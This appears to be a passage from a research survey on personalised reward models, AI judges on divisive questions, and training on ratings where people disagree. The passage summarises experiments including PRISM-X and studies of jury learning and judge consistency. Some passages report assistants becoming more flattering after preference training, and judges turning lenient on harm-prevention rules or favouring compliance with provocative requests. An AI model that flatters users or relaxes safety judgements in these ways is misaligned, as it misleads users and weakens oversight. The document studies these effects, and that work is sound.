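Pranav M R and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding the outcome of the conversation. They started from detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what was asked and sometimes ran out of patience. The assistant then wrote its own description of the image, and its reward was the share of the hidden details it included.

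They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, in which participants tried to reproduce a reference image. With the trained assistant, people came significantly closer to the image while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time. Participants could consult the reference image, so every question had a definite answer. Someone with no preference might give a non-attitude, an answer that reflects no real opinion.

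A model can also get a useful reply to its clarifying question and still answer badly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the decision to ask from the quality of the answer that follows, and finds that answer quality is the remaining bottleneck in its question-answering tests. In terms of the bound, a reply can remove the context error, but the judging error remains until the model learns what that kind of user needs.

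## Experiments that tell reward models who is judging

Two people who make the same request for the same purpose can want different answers. A reward model can account for this if its input describes the person judging. That person may be the user, whose preferences then shape a personalised assistant, or a member of a panel that the developer picks to decide for everyone.

### Demographic traits and survey answers

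Some of the most detailed experiments concern offensive comments rather than AI answers, because a large public dataset of comments includes facts about each rater. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) put a short description of the rater in front of each comment and trained a language model to predict that rater's score. The description included traits such as age, race and political leaning, and survey answers such as whether the rater thinks toxic posts are a problem.

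*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had already used the same ratings with a different design. Its network combines lists of numbers that represent the comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater. It learns the list for each individual from their other ratings, much as a film service learns a subscriber's taste.

The table shows how far each system's predictions were from individual raters' scores, on average:

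| What the model receives besides the comment | Fleisig and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Demographic traits | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Traits and survey answers | 0.69 | – |
| Traits and the rater's identity | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Including raters' traits reduced the error by about a tenth in both systems. Adding the rater's identity greatly improved Gordon and colleagues' system but made Fleisig and colleagues' system worse. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model could make little use of an ID number written into the text.

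The best result, 0.69, may also depend on recognising individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so most full descriptions match only one person. The model could have learned the habits of particular people without learning how, say, older women judge comments.

Such detailed descriptions are also a privacy risk. Fleisig and colleagues found that answers to three questions predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographic traits, with an error of 0.79. The questions covered race, social media use and whether the rater considers toxic posts a problem. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of answers. But results for single traits were erratic. Adding the rater's gender alone raised the model's error from 0.88 to 1.0, although the model could have learned to give that input no weight. Small differences between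 versions may therefore be accidents of training.

### Whether traits help beyond identifying people

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets in which 2,614 raters in the United States had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of texts, or the safety of conversations with an AI. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each rating. The model received the text alone or with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

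For new texts judged by raters in the training data, traits improved the predictions, but IDs improved them much more, and adding traits to the IDs made no substantial difference. Neither helped for raters who weren't in the training data. This is expected for IDs, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how different groups judge texts.

Orlikowski and colleagues then compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who had a common one. The gains from traits came mostly from the unique combinations, which work like an ID. They also wrote IDs as text, so that format alone can't explain why IDs did poorly in the earlier study. Their language model was much larger than the earlier study's, and their raters had each supplied about 40 to 350 ratings, compared with about 20 in the earlier study.

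The finding strengthens the objection that describing raters by demographic group encourages stereotyping. Giving a reward model a new user's age and race would probably improve its predictions of that user's preferences only a little, and the model might attribute to the user opinions they don't hold. But the study covered only four broad traits. A fact closely tied to the question can be far more useful, such as family income when a user asks for advice about the Pell Grant. In the data on offensive comments, the rater's opinion about toxic posts was the most useful single fact, slightly ahead of race.

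Even the large gains from knowing a rater's identity may overstate how much a reward model would improve. Some raters are stricter than others on every item, and Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single adjustment per rater made predictions of toxicity ratings far more accurate. But strictness cancels out when a rater compares two answers, because only the difference between their rewards matters. To choose between answers, a reward model has to learn which raters would rank them differently, and knowing who gives low scores doesn't help with that.

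### A chosen panel of simulated raters

Some decisions need one verdict for everyone, such as whether to remove a comment. Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose judgement should count. The developer fills the seats of a twelve-person jury by trait, for example with six women and six men. The system picks matching raters at random from the dataset, predicts each one's score for the comment and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median:

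$$\text{verdict}(x)=\operatorname{median}_{j}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i\in J_j}\hat s_i(x)\right)$$

Here $J_j$ is the j-th jury and $\hat s_i(x)$ is the predicted score of juror i for comment x.

Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 2, everyone else would rate it 0.5, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. If that group holds k of the 12 jury seats, the average is 0.5 + 0.125k, so the verdict changes to toxic at five seats. The system can search for such tipping points, which shows a developer how much the verdict depends on who sits on the jury.

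To check the predictions, the researchers used 550 sets of ten ratings as real juries. Jury learning's predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. The standard model was also much worse at predicting individual Black raters' scores than Asian raters' scores, with errors of 1.12 and 0.83. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

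The researchers also asked content moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of raters, which developers usually make without discussing it, affects the verdicts, though not that the new verdicts were better.

A jury's makeup can also depend on the content, for instance by including more women when a comment is about women. Fleisig and colleagues automated this with a second model that names the group a comment targets. They then predicted how raters from that group would score the comment, which reduced the error for the group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. The second model named exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 comments they checked by hand. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that predicted opinions should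 not replace recruiting people from these groups, since a developer could claim to have consulted people who never saw the comment.

### A code inferred from a few comparisons

A new user of an assistant has no ID in the training data, but might be willing to make a few choices between answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use such choices to infer a code z for the person. The reward r(A, z) then depends on both the answer A and the code, and the Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices as before.

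A network called an encoder reads a small set C of the person's earlier comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over codes, written q(z | C). Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$E_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\ln\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen},z)-r(\text{rejected},z)\big)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards codes that help predict the person's other choices. The second, a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from a standard distribution p(z), discourages the encoder from overfitting to a few comparisons.

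A few informative choices can be enough to infer what a user prefers. Suppose half of all users prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, and each follows their preference 80% of the time. After one choice of a brief answer, the user is four times as likely to prefer brevity as detail, and after three in a row, 64 times as likely. A choice that both kinds of user would make doesn't help tell them apart. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that the diversity that matters for learning is variation that could change which answer the system recommends, and that demographic variety alone doesn't guarantee it.

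Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, each of whom always chose the answer with the higher score on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two such users, the method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a standard reward model. A distributional model got 49.6%, because it predicts the spread of opinion but not which opinion a given user holds. With four users, the method scored 61.5% and the standard model 53.5%. The researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so the standard model was bound to do badly and the gap would be smaller on ordinary data.

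They also reversed some of the choices given to the encoder, to imitate careless users. The method still beat the standard model when a quarter of the choices were reversed, and matched it when half were, at which point the choices carried no information. More comparisons made the method more robust. However, this tested only random mistakes. The encoder cannot distinguish a person who consistently misreads the task from one with unusual taste.

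*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the encoder's code can "collapse", becoming nearly the same for every user. If the reward model can predict most choices without the code, the encoder can ignore the user's comparisons and bring the penalty to zero with little loss of accuracy. The proposed remedy builds on checking whether the code changes when all of a user's choices are reversed.

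### A profile in words

Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer a written profile, which the user can read, unlike a code made of numbers. They started with five invented user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the answers in their preference reversal dataset as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo between 2 and 32 of one user's choices, asked it to describe that user, and passed the description to their context-conditioned reward model.

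| Profile given to the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Two choices therefore gave about 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and 32 gave about 85%. Nearly three quarters of the gain at 32 choices came from two users whose preferences conflicted with the model's defaults. Accuracy rose from 31% to 76% for one of them, but only from 53% to 61% for a third user.

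The same language model generated the users and their choices and inferred their profiles, which probably made the task easier than it would be with people. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced only 73.8% of its own choices when it scored the answers with the true profiles. One advantage of a written profile is that a user could read it and correct a wrong guess.

### Real people and their few ratings

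PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored AI replies, is one of the few that record real differences between identifiable people. The participants came from 75 countries and included samples of 300 each in the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They first answered questions about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked with AI models about topics of their choice, their values and controversial subjects. For each opening message, they scored replies from up to four models and continued with the one they liked best.

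The data contain 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, or about 46 ratings and five conversations per person. Participants wrote their own messages, so two people rarely judged the same reply. The data therefore show what each person liked but don't directly measure how often people would disagree about a given reply.

Other datasets have even less data per person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from people with enough usable ratings, which left 723 PRISM participants and only 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also uses a dataset of summaries in which 40 raters judged about 3,750 pairs each, but such raters are not typical users.

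One way to cope with few ratings is to learn less about each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns K reward functions from everyone's data and represents person n by K weights:

$$r_n(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{nk}\,V_k(x)$$

If one shared function rewards brevity and another rewards warmth, the model only has to learn from a new user's ratings how much that user cares about each. It can't represent a taste that no combination of the shared functions captures, and people who are unlike the other raters are most likely to have such tastes.

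Statisticians use another remedy, partial pooling, which mixes a person's own average with everyone's. Let W be the variance of a person's ratings around their own average, and B the variance between different people's averages. With n ratings from a person, their own average gets the weight

$$w=\frac{n}{n+W/B}$$

and the overall average gets the rest. If W is four times B, six ratings earn a weight of 0.6. If people barely differ from each other, B is close to zero and the estimate stays near the overall average. This protects against personalising to random error. *PEBS* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, arguing that a pooled model fits an average rater who does not correspond to any actual person.

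Privacy measures can make the shortage worse. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts Poddar and colleagues' method to federated learning, which keeps users' data on their own devices. A small local dataset makes the estimate of each person's code unstable, so the new method also uses summary information from other users.

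### A blind test with the same people

The best evidence on whether personalisation works for real people comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four assistants without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted assistants used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Assistant | Favorite after the first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the untuned assistant |
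|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Untuned, with a description of the user in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Each person's code combined shared components using that person's own weights, as in low-rank reward modelling. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests personalised assistants and gives only indirect evidence about personalised reward models.

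Training on pooled ratings produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal code added a statistically significant 1.5 points out of 100, but after a full conversation participants did not rank either trained assistant first significantly more often than the other. Compared with the untuned assistant, participants would have paid $0.43 a week more for the personalised one and $0.33 more for the one trained on pooled ratings.

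This benefit is much smaller than the experiments with simulated users suggest. People may mostly want the same things from an assistant, or 46 ratings may be too few to learn what is particular to one person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people with different preferences often ask about different things, so a model trained on everyone can partly adapt to them through their prompts. Changes of mind are a less likely cause, since 92% of participants said that what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

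The assistants given descriptions in their instructions may have done poorly partly because they wrote the shortest replies, and participants liked longer ones. After the researchers controlled for length, the disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Larger models might also use such descriptions better.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of collecting the information. Methods in which people knowingly state or rate their preferences scored 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics and chat history. Inferring psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable. So of the methods described here, learning from a person's deliberate ratings has the strongest case for being consensual.

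Many developers of personalised reward models still rely on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests its method on two datasets built like Poddar and colleagues' and on a third that simulates users by combining existing reward models. Kirk and colleagues measured how well a simulation can stand in for a person by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite assistant 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their top-ranked assistant 69% of the time. The simulation closely reproduced the assistants' overall popularity but swapped the top two, which differed only in the personal code. Comparing those two shows whether personalisation helps, and the simulation got that comparison wrong.

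*P-GenRM* (2026) reports that fine-tuned reward models without personalisation correctly predict about 63% of real people's choices in PRISM and 67% to 71% in Chatbot Arena. On PRISM, a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. Some of the remaining errors may reflect personal taste, but PRISM participants' own scores contain contradictions, so even a perfect personalised model would fall short of 100%.

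### Preferences that a developer should not follow

A model can predict someone's choices accurately and still serve them badly. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on pooled ratings and personalised training both made the assistants more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated replies with these traits higher. Personalisation was therefore not the cause, but a personal code would let an assistant flatter each user in the way that works best on them.

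Personalizing a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Training on two datasets made the model much better at predicting users' choices but substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning, a loss the paper calls a "personalization tax". Training on a third dataset, where users differed little, had little effect on how well it judged safety and reasoning.

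A developer could limit the damage by letting personal preferences decide only among answers that meet a shared standard for safety and accuracy. A user who likes short answers about medicines would get a short answer that still warned about a dangerous dose. Someone would still have to set that standard, however, and raters disagree about safety as well as style.

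## Tests of AI judges on questions that divide people

When people disagree about an answer, the votes of a panel of raters show it, but an AI judge's verdict shows it only if the judge calls a tie or expresses doubt. Researchers have tested whether judges do this on divisive questions, and whether judges can predict how people would split when asked to do so directly.

### Verdicts on divided pairs

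*Diverging Preferences*, which found trained reward models as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones, put the same pairs to an AI judge. The judge used a common prompt that allows ties. The table shows how often it named a winner:

| How raters judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
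| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when most raters saw a tie. On HelpSteer2, it also picked one somewhat less often when raters' preferences diverged, but not when the raters were most strongly divided.

The researchers argue that an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. This is debatable, because a judge asked which answer is better can reasonably choose A if three of four raters prefer it. The prompt also didn't ask whether people would agree. The results therefore show that developers can't detect disagreement from a judge's ordinary verdicts, but the model might still be able to predict it.

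The judge also consistently favoured certain kinds of answer. In divided MultiPref pairs where one answer complied with a provocative request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, a refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and one that plainly said it could not comply won 22%.

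On a separate set of underspecified prompts, the judge gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.94. The researchers found the same pattern among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. There, the benchmark's own judge always preferred complying to refusing, and clarifying questions lost in five of six cases.

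The 68% figure may overstate the bias, since many of the raters may also have preferred the complying answer. The clarifying questions may also have been worse in other ways. Still, this judge would mark an assistant down for asking about an ambiguous request, even when the developer wants it to ask. An assistant trained on the judge's feedback would probably learn to guess instead.

Other judges lean the other way. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about six percentage points less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as judges than with people. Changing judges may therefore change which side of a divisive question the assistant learns to take.

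### Asking for the split itself

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how raters would divide in five datasets. One contained posts that raters had checked for hate speech, three concerned positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in posts, and the fifth was HelpSteer2.

The models came in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers compared an ordinary chat model with one trained to reason at length. The chat model answered either immediately or after thinking step by step, so there were three ways of answering, including the reasoning model's. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included five worked examples and whether they asked for a percentage or sampled repeated answers. This gave 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 set-ups.

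Let p be the share of raters who gave an item a positive label, such as "hateful", and let $\hat p$ be the model's prediction of that share. The variance of the labels is p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and highest at an even split. Ni and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways:

$$\text{variance correlation} = \operatorname{Corr}\big(p(1-p),\ \hat p(1-\hat p)\big), \qquad \text{distance} = \text{average of } |p-\hat p|$$

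The correlation measures how well the model predicts which items divide people most, and the distance measures how far its predicted shares are from the real ones. Suppose 50%, 30% and 10% of raters call three posts hateful. A model that predicts 50%, 70% and 90% gets the level of disagreement right on every post, so its correlation is 1, but it gets the majority wrong on two posts and its average distance is 0.4. A model that predicts 30% every time has an average distance of 0.13, but its predictions don't indicate which post is the most divisive.

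Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. It did better in 95% of comparisons on correlation and 92.5% on distance. This makes sense because a model that correctly predicts that 60% of raters would say "hateful" should give that label all ten times when asked for the most likely one. Repeated sampling therefore measures the model's uncertainty about the majority's view rather than how divided people are. This suggests that ten replies from one model shouldn't be treated as the votes of ten people.

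Even the percentages predicted disagreement about AI answers poorly. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, the best correlation was 0.23, so the predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement. The best correlation for hate speech was 0.46. No model could reach a correlation of 1 with so few raters per item.

Small language models trained on thousands of human labels did better on some tasks. The best reached correlations of 0.55 for hate speech and 0.53 for negative emotions, but only 0.02 for HelpSteer2. Worked examples in the prompt helped with hate speech but made the predicted shares for HelpSteer2 less accurate. Larger models usually predicted disagreement better, but size helped more reliably with predicting the majority label.

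### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues also selected up to 200 divisive items from each dataset, on which between a third and half of the raters had chosen the minority label. On these items, the models trained to reason beat their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. But step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons.

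Measured by average distance, the models trained to reason were less accurate than step-by-step chat models on all five datasets, with or without worked examples, but they were more accurate than chat models that answered immediately in five of the ten cases. On the random samples, which included many items that raters agreed on, the models trained to reason had the smaller distance in 62% of comparisons.

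Always predicting 50% would give a distance of at most 0.17 on the divisive items, because every true share lies between a third and two thirds. The models' average distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. This comparison is unfair to the models, which had no way to know that every item was divisive, but it also shows a weakness in the test. The small trained models had distances of 0.09 and 0.11 on HelpSteer2's divisive items, probably because they predicted something near 50% for nearly everything. Their correlations on the random sample were close to zero.

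To explain the results, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the rating guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 took raters' different backgrounds into account. They suggest that training on math and programming problems, which have checkable answers, leads a model to look for one correct reading.

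The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 40 items came from a single pair of models, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its prediction. The four smaller reasoning models were also trained to imitate R1's output rather than directly on checkable problems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on such problems.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the probabilities that each of seven reasoning models gave to the possible answers before and after it reasoned. They used three datasets of natural language inference and similar tasks, with labels from 100 people for each item. After reasoning, the probabilities were closer to the spread of human labels in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, although most of the changes were small.

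They then inserted one model's written reasoning into another model's input. In one dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in how often the top answer was correct. But it explained only 9% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the spread of human answers, while the choice of model given the text explained 83%. The reasoning therefore largely determined the top answer, but had much less influence on how the model divided the remaining probability.

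These results are compatible with those of Ni and colleagues, because reasoning can improve a given model's predictions even if training a model to reason makes its predictions worse than a chat model's. Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities behind a model's own answer, and a model that gives one answer nearly all the probability could still correctly predict that 40% of people would disagree with it.

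### Newer models and panels of models

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that the models it tested were less certain on questions where people agreed less. Three people had answered each question by choosing one of two positions or "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, a mismatch with a person usually meant that the model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the person took a side. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was that the model and the person took opposite sides. This describes only the kinds of mismatch, so these three models didn't necessarily have more mismatches than the others.

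Tests on other tasks are less encouraging. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models could identify the emotion in a text but did not reproduce how uncertain people were about it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. An AI judge making two-way decisions scored 0.93 when all five agreed and 0.755 when the most common label had only a plurality. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a label with only a plurality is a weak standard of correctness. The result also doesn't show whether the judge could have identified the contested turns in advance.

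Developers could instead ask several models and treat their disagreement as a warning. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested this on 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The majority vote of GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate when the three disagreed. Prompting models to imitate individual experts produced little variety, but models from different companies produced much more.

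Varying the prompt can also help identify texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that several small open models changed their labels between prompts more often on texts that had divided human coders. Mistral was the main exception and changed its labels less often on those texts.

A panel of models can agree on a question that divides people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models whether they found an argument persuasive. The models agreed only slightly with people (the highest kappa was 0.178, for GPT-5.5) but considerably more with one another. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that people would be unanimous.

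Models may agree because they make the same unstated assumptions. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 sometimes assumed context that a programming problem did not give. For example, it preferred code with the faster average case, while some experts may have been thinking of the worst case.

### When several scores are defensible

Human labels are an unreliable test of an AI judge if raters could reasonably have chosen more than one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the item lacks context or because the instructions don't fully define a term such as "toxic".

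In one of their examples, 20% of raters think that only Yes is a reasonable label, 50% think that only No is, and 30% think that both are. If the form accepts only one label, and raters who see both as reasonable pick either with equal probability, the share who choose Yes is

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.35$$

The result is a 35/65 split, although 50% of raters would accept Yes and 80% would accept No. Now suppose that a developer asks whether a comment is toxic and compares two judges with these raters:

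| | Only Yes is reasonable | Only No is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chooses Yes when forced | Accepts Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Judge 1's reading of the comment matches people's exactly, but it always picks Yes when both labels seem reasonable. Judge 2 never treats both labels as reasonable, yet it matches the forced labels perfectly. A developer who tests the judges on forced labels will choose Judge 2. If the developer wants to remove comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, Judge 2 will wrongly keep this one, which Judge 1 would have removed.

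More forced labels would not solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced labels reveal which sets of labels raters find reasonable only if the form specifies what to do when several apply. Adding a "Maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable, would be enough. This resembles the earlier result that forced votes can't show how many raters have no preference, but here a rater may clearly believe that both labels are correct.

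The researchers tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for a single label and, separately, for every label it considered reasonable. The models varied greatly in how they chose between labels when they had to pick one. When the researchers ranked the models on a toxicity task using the single labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small second to last. When they took all reasonable labels into account, Mistral Small made filtering decisions most like people's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency with people was 30% worse.

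This reversal depends on an assumption about which other labels the human raters might have accepted. The existing datasets contained only their forced labels, so the researchers simulated the others, using a range based on the models' behaviour. The experiment shows that relying on forced labels can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. *Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study in which people could accept several answers, collected the kind of data that would help answer that question.

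Developers don't need to collect every rating again. In the simulations, collecting both forced labels and full sets of reasonable labels for 100 items let developers choose judges almost as well as collecting full sets for every item. If only forced labels exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of labels instead of just the majority label.

### Context that changes a verdict by mistake

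More detailed instructions can settle some of these cases, but a judge may apply a rule differently when the rule is part of a longer list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges on 500 conversations using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Each judge decided whether a conversation broke any rule in the full list, and also checked each rule alone in separate calls.

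In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant replied that melatonin was generally considered safe and said, "I'd probably try it for a few weeks." Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the conversation only against the rule on giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules, including that one.

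Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its overall verdict differs from the most serious of its verdicts on individual rules. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of this increase may come from occasional false alarms accumulating across the rules. A judge that checked 57 rules separately, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, would report at least one violation in about 68% of conversations that had none.

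Verdicts on individual rules also changed, so false alarms can't explain the whole effect. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when judged as part of the full list than when judged alone, and the full list nearly always made the judge more lenient. The judges' overall verdicts almost perfectly matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same reply, so they were combining those verdicts correctly.

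Leniency can be justified when one rule qualifies another. A long answer that breaks a rule about brevity may be justified by a rule about thoroughness, and courts also read a law's provisions in light of one another. Some of the largest changes were on rules about style like these. But the AI judges also became more lenient on some rules that OpenAI gives its highest level of authority, including one about preventing imminent harm. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe an assistant that told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57.

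This is the opposite of the failure in which judges keep the same verdict after a criterion is reversed. A judge should respond to context that changes which answer is better and ignore context that doesn't. Testing only whether verdicts change when context is added would reward a judge even for changes caused by irrelevant context.

The problem affects AI feedback because many training methods, including Constitutional AI, apply one rule at a time. If a developer trains an assistant on a judge's one-rule verdicts and then has the same judge check it against the full list, the check may be more lenient than the training. Liao and colleagues did not test how this mismatch affects the assistant.

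Three of the judges became more consistent when they had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B became less consistent. Training worked better for Gemma-4-31B, whose inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% when it was rewarded for overall verdicts that matched its separate verdicts on the rules. This training treats the separate verdicts as the standard, but the researchers say that training them to match the overall verdicts would be equally valid.

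They also had Gemma-4-31B rewrite the rules to make them less ambiguous. The two best versions made its verdicts consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations where they had been inconsistent, and introduced inconsistency on only 4.0%. Both versions added explicit priorities and exceptions. People can check whether they want those priorities, which is hard to do when a judge weighs the rules against each other without saying how.

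## Training experiments that keep, merge or reweight dissenting ratings

Better scoring of answers helps users only if it leads to better assistants, and most of the experiments described so far tested only the scoring. A smaller group of studies trained assistants on the same ratings in different ways, or worked out in theory what such training can achieve.

### Five ways to handle the same disagreements

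Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Many of the prompts were provocative. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed in about 85% of cases, counting even one-point differences.

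The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the assistants' answers from 0 to 1:

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
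| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Their conclusion is weakened by the fact that averaging, which merges dissent into a single number, did about as well as keeping every rating. Averaging would help even if the disagreement were pure noise, because errors partly cancel out.

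Majority voting was handicapped because three raters choosing among five options often give three different scores, and breaking the tie at random then amounts to picking one rater. Training only on unanimous ratings was handicapped by a lack of data, since only about 15% of answers, roughly 260, had them. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings, but it does little to show that the dissenting ratings were valid.

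Coarser ratings also reduced the effect. When the researchers converted the five-point scale to agree or disagree and dropped neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. The training method mattered more. On combined data for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020.

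The researchers also trained assistants on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White raters' than with Black raters'. These gaps are smaller than the gap between keeping every rating and using the majority vote. Raters also disagreed substantially within each group, where Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44.

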